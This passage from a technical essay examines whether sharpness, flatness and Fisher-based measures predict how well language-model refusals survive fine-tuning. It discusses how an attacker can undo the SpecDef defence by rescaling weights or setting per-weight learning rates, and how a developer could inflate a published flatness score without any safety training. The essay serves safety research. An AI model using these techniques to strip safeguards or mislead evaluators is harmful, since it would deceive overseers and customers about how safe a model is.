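At a high enough $\alpha$, every fine-tuning run diverged at every learning rate tested, usually by the first check at step 10. Before fine-tuning, even an $\alpha$ of a billion changed scores on four general benchmarks by at most one point and barely changed perplexity. Those tests didn't cover refusals, but rescaling leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding errors, so there's little reason to expect refusals to change.

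The premise that equivalent weights are equally robust is therefore far from true for training with AdamW. The protected model, which is sharper, would probably also do very badly on a random-noise test like the $\sigma$-basin, since Rosati and colleagues report that quantization immediately destroys the numerical stability of SpecDef models. A developer who ranked models by how well they withstand this kind of damage would probably put the SpecDef model last, although it is the hardest of them to fine-tune with AdamW.

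More sharpness doesn't always give more protection. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, GPT-OSS-20B passed the harmfulness threshold after 16 steps on average, compared with 580 for the unmodified model. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since at least one run had diverged and the harmfulness classifier sometimes flags garbled text. But Rosati and colleagues accept that the defence failed at this setting. They explain that a moderate $\alpha$ enlarges the gradients, which can speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge. So even with the model, data and optimizer fixed, one can't infer durability from a sharpness score without knowing whether training will diverge.

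The threshold also depends on the optimizer. At $\alpha=1{,}000$, every AdamW relearning run on Llama diverged at four of the five learning rates. No runs diverged at that $\alpha$ with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions. At the highest learning rate tested with Muon, the modified model reached the target in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 for the unmodified model, although the number of steps varied a lot between seeds. At $\alpha=100{,}000$, every Muon run diverged too.

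Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef works even against Newton's method, which uses the inverse of the Hessian, because it worsens the method's guaranteed speed. I doubt this follows, because a worse guarantee doesn't have to mean slower training. The calculation for natural gradient also works with the Hessian in place of the Fisher matrix, so undamped Newton steps are equivalent from both weight settings wherever the Hessian is invertible. The paper's toy experiment can't settle the question, because it used damping, and both Newton's method and natural gradient were only a little better than chance before SpecDef.

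SpecDef's protection is also unusual in that fine-tuning breaks the model instead of preserving its refusals of harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because an attacker wants a working model. But they acknowledge that SpecDef blocks training on all data, and a customer who fine-tunes on harmless data would not want a broken model.

### Prediction and certification

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, from a security setting, where somebody is. A score that depends on the coordinates can be useful in the safety setting. If most customers download the weights and run AdamW with the default settings, the score only needs to predict what AdamW will do from those particular weights. It could do that well even if it would be different for an equivalent set of weights that nobody is going to use. Whether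 any existing score does so is an empirical question.

In the security setting, an attacker can choose different weights. Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, and their proof covers any defence that works only by slowing convergence. The work the attacker must do grows linearly with the size of the model. A good score on the published weights is therefore no guarantee against such an attacker.

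An attacker can get the benefit of rescaled weights without editing them, by setting a different learning rate for each weight. Gradient descent from $(10,\,0.1)$ with learning rate $\eta$ has the same effect as gradient descent from $(1,\,1)$ with a learning rate of $\eta/100$ for the first weight and $100\eta$ for the second. For this kind of rescaling, choosing the coordinates is equivalent to choosing the learning rates, which anyone who fine-tunes an open model can do.

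For certification, the relevant quantity is the worst result over all equivalent weights:

$$R(\theta)=\max_{\theta'\sim\theta}\ \mathrm{ASR}\big(A(\theta',D)\big),$$

where $\theta'\sim\theta$ means that the two settings compute the same function, $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is the data. Rescaling can't change $R$, because two equivalent settings have the same set of equivalents and therefore the same maximum. If we count networks with extra linear layers as equivalent, a model has the same $R$ before and after SpecDef, so SpecDef gets no credit for protection that an attacker can remove.

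Taking the minimum or maximum of a measure over equivalent weights is an old idea, and for simpler quantities it takes little computation. *Path-SGD* starts by measuring the size of a ReLU network as the largest norm of the weights going into any unit. Rescaling changes this measure, but its minimum over all rescalings depends only on the products of weights along each path from input to output. One pass through the network is enough to calculate that minimum.

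Nobody has a comparable shortcut for $R$. Each new weight setting we try requires another fine-tuning run, which can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as that run's result. A certificate needs an upper limit on how bad the worst case is, and that would take a proof.

For harmful data, $R$ may also be too coarse to distinguish between current models. In Peng and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-chat's attack success rate to 85% without any rescaling, so its worst case is at least that high. It might be more informative to measure how much compute an attacker needs to reach a given attack success rate, again starting from the equivalent weights most favourable to the attacker. This measure is also invariant by construction, and it can distinguish between two models that both eventually fail.

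### Comparing models that were trained alike

Defenders of raw flatness scores can reply that developers compare trained models, not arbitrary weights, and training tends to produce weights of a typical scale. The starting point, the step size and weight decay all contribute to this. Under gradient descent with very small steps and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the imbalance $w_1^2-w_2^2$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the initial imbalance matters less as training continues. If two models were trained the same way, a difference in their flatness probably isn't due to an arbitrary difference in scale.

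I think this is a good defence of some comparisons. It works best when researchers apply several safety methods to one model, as Bach and colleagues did with Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so all the versions have nearly the same scales. The defence is weaker for a table that ranks Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models by VISAGE, since the developers of Llama and Mistral used different training recipes and haven't published all the details.

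Models count as "trained alike" only if they were also treated alike after training. Applying SpecDef to GPT-OSS-20B takes under 15 seconds, so two models with identical training histories can end up with very different raw scores.

A fairly easy way to check whether scale is driving a particular ranking is to rescale every model so that paired weights have equal norms, confirm that the models' answers are unchanged, and compute the scores again. If the ranking stays the same, differences in the relative scale of paired weights weren't responsible for it. This check wouldn't rule out effects from the more general symmetries of attention or show that the score predicts anything about fine-tuning.

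### Raising a score without changing the model

The defence from typical weights assumes that nobody is trying to get a good score. If customers or regulators relied on published flatness scores, developers would have a reason to choose weights that score well, and they could do so without any safety training.

How much a developer could improve the score by rescaling depends on the test. When a test adds noise to both halves of a rescaled pair, rebalancing can improve the score only up to a limit. But suppose the test adds noise of a fixed size to every matrix and none to the normalization gains. A developer could divide all those gains by 10 and multiply every matrix that takes a normalized vector as input by 10. The model's answers would stay the same, but the same noise in those matrices would cause a tenth of the error. A factor of 1,000 would reduce the error to a thousandth, and only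 numerical precision limits how large the factor can be.

Scaling the noise to each weight matrix, as in VISAGE, stops a developer from improving the score by rescaling whole matrices, but not by rebalancing individual neurons. An auditor who has the weights could bring every model to an agreed scale before testing it, but a customer who sees only the published score can't tell whether the developer made the model safer or just multiplied some of its weights by 10.

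## Sharpness measures built to ignore rescaling

An evaluator can use a sharpness measure that rescaling doesn't change, instead of checking whether someone has rescaled the model. Researchers have built several, mostly to predict generalization, and they differ a lot in which changes to the weights they ignore. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether any of them predicts how well a language model's safety survives fine-tuning.

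### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, scale each perturbation to the weight it changes, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. The element-by-element version of their measure is

$$\max_{\|\delta/|\theta|\,\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta),$$

where the division is entry by entry. In the two-weight network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, this limits the relative changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the weights. The slope becomes $w_1w_2(1+r_1)(1+r_2)$, which depends on the original weights only through their product. With $\rho=0.1$, the highest loss is 0.011 at both $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Within an ordinary ball of that radius, it was 0.011 at one point and 0.50 at the other.

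Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness is invariant to any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the loss, including rescaling of single neurons. They point out that scaling the noise to the norm of a whole layer, as VISAGE does, doesn't provide this invariance. VISAGE's developers could protect it against neuron rescaling by scaling the noise to each weight instead.

That switch would make VISAGE sensitive to rotations, which don't currently affect it. For example, if a row of a matrix is $(1,\,0)$, element-by-element noise changes only the first entry. Rotating the row by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$, and the noise then changes both entries independently, so it also moves the row in a direction it couldn't before.

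Element-by-element noise doesn't solve the problem with attention either. In the earlier example of a head with two value rows and two output columns, the typical error still grows about tenfold if the rows and columns lie along the coordinate axes.

Another drawback is that a weight of exactly zero can't move under this measure, although ordinary training can move it. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size to keep the calculation stable, which makes the invariance only approximate.

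Andriushchenko and colleagues point out another problem with measures based on the usual training loss. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its final scores makes it more confident without changing its answers, and its adaptive sharpness falls towards zero. Similarly, a language model could appear flatter because it is more confident in its refusals, even if its most likely response to every prompt is unchanged. Dividing the scores by their typical spread fixes this problem for classifiers.

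Kwon and colleagues tested the measure on image classifiers trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, and amounts of weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They compared sharpness with the generalization gap using rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper networks always have larger gaps and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

| What varied between the networks | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
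|---|---|---|
| All four settings | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout only | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Most of the improvement came from weight decay, which directly changes the size of the weights. Differences in weight size had also made Li and colleagues' loss plots misleading. The correction therefore helped where scale was the problem but did very little elsewhere.

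### Relative flatness

Another approach is to multiply the curvature of a layer by the squared size of its weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, propose

$$\kappa_l=\|W_l\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_l),$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $H_l$ is the part of the Hessian for that layer. Multiplying the layer by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|W_l\|^2$ by $\alpha^2$ and divides the curvature by $\alpha^2$, so the product stays the same. The trace can replace the top eigenvalue.

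In one experiment, a small image network was trained many times with different starting weights and batch sizes. The trace version of a sharpness measure built to ignore rescaling, computed for the last hidden layer, had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error. When the layers were rescaled by random factors between 5 and 25, the raw Hessian measures lost most of their correlation with the error, while the measures built to ignore rescaling were unaffected.

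This version ignores the rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, replaced it with a more detailed formula,

$$\kappa(W)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of the layer's matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. A larger value means a sharper minimum, despite the name. In the two-weight network, it equals $w_1^2w_2^2=1$ for either weight, at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

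The formula comes from a link between weights and features, the numbers $\phi$ that a layer receives as input:

$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi.$$

Changing the features by a matrix $A$ has the same effect as changing the weights by $WA$. Relative flatness approximates how much the loss rises, on average, after small random changes to the features.

This construction solves part of the attention problem. If we replace the value matrix $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and cancel $M$ in the output matrix, the perturbed value matrix becomes $M(W_V+W_VA)$. The output matrix still cancels $M$, so relative flatness measured on the value matrix is the same for every invertible $M$. Relative flatness measured on the output matrix can change, because $M$ changes the features that matrix receives. Petzka and colleagues fix the simpler case of neuron rescaling by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training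 examples.

Relative flatness covers only one layer at a time, so the evaluator has to choose a layer or a way to combine several. The theory behind it also assumes that small changes to the features don't change the correct answer. In tests on artificial data, its correlation with generalization disappeared when this assumption failed. The assumption probably fails in places for refusal, because a harmless request and a harmful one can be very similar.

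### Correcting the Hessian with a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues correct for changes of coordinates by making the rule for measuring distance explicit. A metric $G$ is a positive-definite matrix that assigns a small step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. They replace the Hessian $H$ with

$$E=G^{-1}H.$$

If $J$ is the Jacobian of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum of the loss $H$ becomes $J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}$ and $G$ becomes $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$. $E$ therefore becomes $JEJ^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as $E$.

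When we recorded the second weight as $v=100w_2$, the top Hessian eigenvalue at $w_1=10,\ w_2=0.1$ fell from 100.01 to 0.02. Ordinary distance in the old coordinates corresponds to the metric $G=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1/10{,}000)$ in the new ones. If $H$ is the Hessian in the new coordinates, the top eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ is again 100.01.

The correction works for any metric $G$ that we transform along with the coordinates. We also have to choose $G$, keep track of it and compute with its inverse, which can be difficult for a model with billions of weights.

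If $G$ is the same everywhere in weight space, the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ usually still differ between $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. To remove the difference, $G$ must vary from point to point in a way that matches the function-preserving symmetry. One choice is $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/w_1^2,\,1/w_2^2)$, which measures relative changes to the weights. The eigenvalues are then 0 and 2 at both points. This choice of metric gives the small-perturbation version of adaptive sharpness, and the Fisher matrix is another possible choice.

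### Quotient flatness

A quotient space treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point. For the two-weight network with positive weights, each point of the quotient space is a slope $s=w_1w_2$, and both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are the point $s=1$. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the loss's Hessian on this space:

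$$\mathrm{Flat}^Q=\mathrm{tr}\big(G_Q^{-1}H_Q\big).$$

Here $H_Q$ is the Hessian in the quotient space and $G_Q$ is a metric there. A larger value again means a sharper solution. The value is invariant to every symmetry used to build the quotient space, and to changes of coordinates if we convert the metric too.

Symmetry doesn't determine $G_Q$. In the two-weight example, we could measure changes in slope absolutely, so that a change from 10 to 11 equals a change from 1 to 2, or relatively, so that it equals a change from 1 to 1.1. Suppose two networks with slopes of 1 and 10 each fit their own data perfectly, and each has loss $\tfrac12(s-s^*)^2$, where $s^*$ is the right slope for its data. They are equally sharp under the absolute measure, but the second is a hundred times as sharp under the relative one.

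With a fixed metric, Miyagawa proves a chain of results for networks that fit their training data perfectly under a squared-error loss. It starts from a stability condition: near the solution, one step of SGD must not increase the expected squared distance from it. With batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, stability implies

$$\mathrm{Flat}^Q\le\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

For one example per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound is 20. Flatness then limits how quickly the network's output changes with its input:

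$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\le K\,\mathrm{Flat}^Q.$$

The constant $K$ depends on the first layer's weights, the size of the inputs and the metric. If nearly all new inputs lie close to training examples, and both the network and the correct answer vary slowly near those examples, the error on new inputs is small.

The chain uses an idealized SGD that steps in the quotient space. Ordinary SGD steps in weight space and behaves differently at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, which are the same point in the quotient space. So a stable run of ordinary SGD doesn't directly establish the bound.

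Miyagawa tested the results on two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied the flatness bound. In a second test, 28 of 32 networks fitted their data closely enough, and all 28 had errors below the final bound. All the test inputs were within 0.15 of a training input, so the closeness condition held by design. These tests support the algebra but give little evidence about whether the bounds are tight or useful in large models.

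Language models also train on cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next word, not squared error. Miyagawa notes that cross-entropy adds a term that breaks the main identity in the proof.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) addresses the infinite-volume problem that Dinh and colleagues found. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The LLC measures how fast the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum $\theta^*$ shrinks as we lower the allowed increase in loss, rather than the volume itself.

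Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in a small, bounded neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ whose loss is less than $L(\theta^*)+\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The logarithm appears only at certain points, such as where two curves of zero loss cross, and elsewhere $m=1$.

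For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the condition $w^2<\epsilon$ gives an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$.

| Allowed increase in loss | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

A lower LLC therefore means the low-loss region shrinks more slowly. With $n$ weights and positive curvature in every direction, the LLC is $n/2$. The LLC is lower if the loss is flat, or flatter than a quadratic, in some directions.

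In the two-weight network, the part of the low-loss strip between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=10$ has area $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\ln 10$. The whole strip has infinite area, but the area of any finite piece shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is therefore ½ everywhere on the curve.

The same reasoning explains why the LLC is invariant to any smooth change of the weights with a smooth inverse, whether it is a symmetry or a change of coordinates. Close to the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive numbers, which can alter the constant $c$ but not the exponent $\lambda$. The LLC's invariance therefore includes transformations by general matrices in attention, which adaptive sharpness doesn't cover.

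However, the LLC is also unaffected by ordinary differences in curvature. The losses $w^2$ and $1{,}000{,}000\,w^2$ both have an LLC of ½, although the low-loss region of the second is a thousand times narrower. Two models could therefore have the same LLC even if one loses its safety after a far smaller change to its weights.

Like curvature, the LLC has to be computed from a smooth substitute for the attack success rate (ASR), such as a loss based on the log-probability of refusals. If it were computed from ASR itself, it would be zero for every model whose ASR is constant near its weights, no matter how wide that region is.

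Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near $\theta^*$. The usual estimator is

$$\hat\lambda=N\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)\big]-L(\theta^*)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ is usually $1/\log N$, and the samples come from a distribution with density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-N\beta L(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

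Without the last term, this gives exactly ½ for $w^2$ and ¼ for $w^4$. The last term, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples close to the chosen minimum. It uses straight-line distance, so the result depends on scale again.

For a quadratic loss with one curved direction of curvature $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{N\beta k}{N\beta k+\gamma}.$$

If $N\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 100, the quadratic approximation gives 0.33 at $(1,1)$ and 0.50 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although the true value is ½ at both. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the difference but lets the samples move further from the minimum.

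The sampling method can cause the same problem. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a common choice, alternates gradient steps with random noise of equal strength on every weight. The sharpest direction limits its step size, so its steps must be about fifty times smaller at $(10,\,0.1)$ than at $(1,1)$. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, they will have covered different amounts of the low-loss region. Anyone comparing estimated LLCs should therefore check that rescaling the model doesn't change them.

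### Which changes each measure ignores

The table compares the exact measures. "Same" means that the change can't alter the value.

| Measure | Scale single neurons | Rotate the running vector | General matrix between values and outputs | Smooth change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness, element by element | Same | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |
| Relative flatness of one layer | Same for the layer's own neurons | Same | Same for the value matrix only | Usually changes |
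| $G^{-1}H$, with ordinary distance as $G$ | Changes | Same | Changes | Same if $G$ is converted |
| Quotient flatness | Same if the quotient includes it | Same if the quotient includes it | Same if the quotient includes it | Same if the metric is converted |
| LLC | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Invariance is not enough

It's easy to make a measure invariant. A score that gives every model a 7 is invariant to any change but contains no information. A less obvious example is setting $G=H$ wherever the Hessian $H$ is invertible. Then $G^{-1}H$ is the identity matrix, and every such minimum has the same sharpness.

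A sensible metric can produce almost the same result. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) measure the distance between two nearby networks by how much their outputs differ on a set of inputs. They found that curvature corrected with this metric described training in small networks better than raw curvature did. But when a network fits its training data perfectly under a squared-error loss, the Hessian equals the metric up to a constant factor, provided both use the same inputs. Dividing the Hessian by the metric then gives the same curvature for every perfect fit, in every direction that changes the outputs. Away from a perfect fit, the corrected curvature can still vary.

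The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a simple network in which each input has its own pair of weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the output depends only on the products $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the common sharpness measures reduce to short formulas. For two invented networks that fit their data perfectly, they give:

| Invariant measure | Formula | $\beta=(3,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ | $\beta=(1,\,1,\,1,\,1)$ |
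|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, noise on $u_i$ scaled by $\sqrt{\lvert u_i/v_i\rvert}$ | $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 3.3 | 4 |
| Average case, noise scaled to each weight | $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ | 9.03 | 4 |
| Worst case, noise on $u_i$ scaled by $\sqrt{\lvert u_i/v_i\rvert}$ | $\max_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | 3 | 1 |

All three measures are invariant to rescaling $u_i$ against $v_i$, but the first network is flatter by one of them and sharper by the other two. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that the sum of $|\beta_i|$ is a good guide to generalization when the correct answer depends on only a few inputs, while the largest $|\beta_i|$ suits problems where many inputs matter. The right measure depends on the data. When only a few inputs mattered, even the best measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss across 200 trained networks.

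Petzka and colleagues' 2020 experiments with 110 versions of a small image network suggest the same conclusion. Of the five measures they compared, relative flatness correlated most strongly with generalization. The Fisher–Rao norm correlated most weakly, and it was the only one of the other four that is invariant to rescaling.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' doubts about adaptive sharpness rest on tests of several groups of networks:

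- Among 56 image transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual kinds of images.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, no correlation was above 0.04, although on one test the error rate ranged from about 45% to 95%.
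- Among small convolutional networks, sharpness correlated strongly with error when the networks used the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), but not when all the networks were compared together.

The CLIP result is the most relevant to fine-tuning. Higher learning rates produced flatter models but also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. A developer who picked the flattest model would have tended to pick one that had lost more of its earlier abilities. Later fine-tuning can also erase safety training, so a developer who picks the flattest model could lose that too.

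More recent work partly supports flatness measures. Da Silva and colleagues define sharpness on a quotient space that removes the symmetries of attention, and report that it correlates strongly with generalization for transformers on text and images. Adaptive sharpness is a first approximation to their measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for another measure, but Mason-Williams and colleagues' results from the same year conflict with these findings. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence against adaptive sharpness as a general guide, but they don't rule out every symmetry-corrected measure.

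### What this means for safety

Most experiments on these measures use image classifiers, small language classifiers and toy networks. Researchers have mainly used the LLC to study how networks develop during training. To test any of the measures on safety, someone would need to compute it on the refusals of many models, fine-tune all the models in the same way, and check whether it predicts the ASR after fine-tuning better than the ASR before fine-tuning does.

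There is also reason to expect some of them to do badly at this. Gradient descent behaves very differently at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, yet adaptive sharpness, relative flatness, quotient flatness and the exact LLC each have the same value at both points. SpecDef is a more practical example. The layers it inserts can make fine-tuning diverge, but in theory they don't change the LLC as long as they are invertible and trainable.

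Invariant measures are better suited to input robustness and to the worst ASR over all equivalent weights, since rescaling affects neither. Researchers would still have to show that a measure predicts either outcome.

For fine-tuning with a known optimizer, it makes more sense to use the metric that matches the optimizer. If each training step is $-\eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L$ with a fixed $G$, the stability limit of $2/\eta$ applies to the largest eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$. The matching metric is ordinary distance for plain gradient descent, and for Adam it is based on the optimizer's record of past squared gradients. When Kristiadi and colleagues measured sharpness with Adam's own metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of SGD. For plain gradient descent, the matching metric gives the raw Hessian $H$, and it is an advantage for this purpose that rescaling changes it.

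## What Fisher-based safety measures keep fixed and what they do not

Several research groups use the Fisher information matrix $F$ to explain why fine-tuning breaks refusals. The change in a model's outputs that $F$ predicts for a given change in its weights stays the same when the weights are rescaled. But most of the numbers these groups report are eigenvalues of $F$ or projections onto the most sensitive directions, and rescaling changes both.

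### The quantity that rescaling preserves

For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. A rescaling $T$ turns $\Delta\theta$ into $T\Delta\theta$ and, as in the natural-gradient calculation, $F$ into $T^{-\top}FT^{-1}$, so

$$(T\Delta\theta)^\top\,(T^{-\top}FT^{-1})\,(T\Delta\theta)=\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

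A smooth change of coordinates also preserves this quantity, but only in the limit of small steps, because it can bend straight lines.

The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix can change even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose the two-weight network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ has a random output with mean $f(x)$ and variance 1, and the input is fixed at 1. At any point with $w_1w_2=1$, its Fisher matrix is the same as the Hessian from the earlier example, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

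Raising $w_1$ by 0.1 at $(1,1)$ changes the slope from 1 to 1.1. The matching change at $(10,\,0.1)$ is to raise $w_1$ by 1.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $w_1$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| New slope | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top eigenvalue of $F$ | 2 | 100.01 |
| Squared overlap between the change's direction and the top eigenvector | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

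The change at $(10,\,0.1)$ barely overlaps with the sensitive direction, but it has the same effect on the output as the other change because the step is longer and the eigenvalue is larger. Overlap alone is therefore not enough to compare their effects.

Rescaling also preserves the rank of $F$, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change how evenly the total is spread across them. Suppose a model contains two independent copies of this network, each handling half of the safety prompts. With all weights at 1, the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling one copy to $(10,\,0.1)$ raises its eigenvalue to 98% of the total. Evidence that safety depends on a few sensitive directions may therefore partly reflect the scale of the weights.

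### The alignment instability condition

Springer and colleagues use the Fisher matrix to make precise their argument that fine-tuning can drift into safety-sensitive directions that it avoids at first. They follow gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training time $t$ corresponds roughly to the learning rate times the number of steps. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights $\theta^*$, and $H_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the Hessian of that loss. Then

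$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}H_{\mathrm{ft}}\,g+O(t^3).$$

The gradient may avoid the sensitive directions while $H_{\mathrm{ft}}\,g$, which describes how the path bends, does not. Let $P$ be the projection onto the top $d$ eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

- *Low-rank sensitivity*: the top $d$ eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
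- *Initial orthogonality*: $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
- *Curvature coupling*: $\|F^{1/2}P\,H_{\mathrm{ft}}\,g\|\ge\gamma$, where $F^{1/2}$ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Under this condition, movement in the sensitive directions grows in proportion to $t^2$. The loss of safety $\Delta u$, measured as the drop in the average log-probability of the desired responses, grows with the square of that movement, which leads to the quartic law

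$$\Delta u=\Omega(\lambda\gamma^2t^4).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". Doubling the training time would multiply the predicted loss of safety by sixteen, compared with four if the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues conclude that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under the condition, and that removing the sensitive part of the gradient only at the start can't prevent it.

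The proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a term in $t^4$ minus an error term in $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is much larger than $t^4$, so the bound is negative where the law is supposed to hold.

A small counterexample shows that the error term can cancel the predicted damage. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. Its output on safety prompts has mean $m=a+b^2/2$ and variance 1, and its fine-tuning loss is $-b\,e^{-a}$. At the start, the safety Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, the gradient is perpendicular to the sensitive direction, and $\gamma=1$, so all three parts of the condition hold. But as training raises $b$, it lowers $a$ by exactly $b^2/2$, so $m$ stays at zero and the model's safety never changes.

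An appendix to the paper also requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the sensitive directions rotate. This example doesn't meet that requirement, but the appendix proof subtracts the same kind of $t^3$ term.

A more careful expansion partly rescues the law. If the gradient has exactly no first-order effect on the safety outputs, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{t^4}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla\log\pi\cdot H_{\mathrm{ft}}\,g+g^\top(\nabla^2\log\pi)\,g\big)^2\Big],$$

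where the average is over safety prompts and the model's own responses. The first term inside the brackets comes from the bend in the training path. The second comes from the way outputs curve even when the weights move in a straight line, and in the counterexample it cancels the first. When the terms don't cancel, the damage does start in proportion to $t^4$, but its size doesn't depend on $\gamma$ alone.

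### What the quartic law predicts about gradient descent

Rescaling can also change the exponent of $t$ in the initial growth of damage. Suppose a model's safety output is $p+q$, with $p=w_1w_2$ and $q=w_3w_4$, and the fine-tuning data push $p$ down and $q$ up equally hard. When all four weights are 1, the two effects cancel at first, so initial orthogonality holds. If we rescale the first pair to $(10,\,0.1)$, $p$ changes about fifty times as fast as $q$, and the safety output falls immediately. The damage then initially grows in proportion to $t^2$, even though the function, data and optimizer are the same.

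| Quantity | Effect of rescaling the weights |
|---|---|
| KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models | Same |
| $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ for a finished fine-tuning run | Same |
| Rank of $F$ | Same |
| Eigenvalues of $F$, and how concentrated they are | Changes |
| Sensitive subspace and Euclidean projections onto it | Changes |
| Initial orthogonality of the gradient | Changes |
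| Curvature coupling $\gamma$ | Changes |

The first two rows assume that we rescale the original and fine-tuned models in the same way.

The condition is still useful even though it depends on scale. Ordinary gradient descent behaves differently after rescaling, so a theory of it should depend on scale too. The corrected law makes a testable prediction for someone who fine-tunes a particular set of published weights with small, plain gradient steps. If the first-order effect on refusals is close to zero, damage should start slowly and then accelerate. But we can't determine from a model's outputs alone whether it satisfies the condition, and using Adam or a rescaled copy of the weights could produce a different result.

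Springer and colleagues don't test the growth rate. They say calculating the necessary curvature would take too much compute, and their experiments check only whether the Fisher matrix is concentrated and whether overlap with it matches the damage.

### The Overlap Score

The Overlap Score is an estimate of the quantity that rescaling preserves. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues take the change that fine-tuning made, flatten it into a vector $\Delta w$, and compute

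$$\mathrm{OS}=(R\,\Delta w)^\top F_R\,(R\,\Delta w),$$

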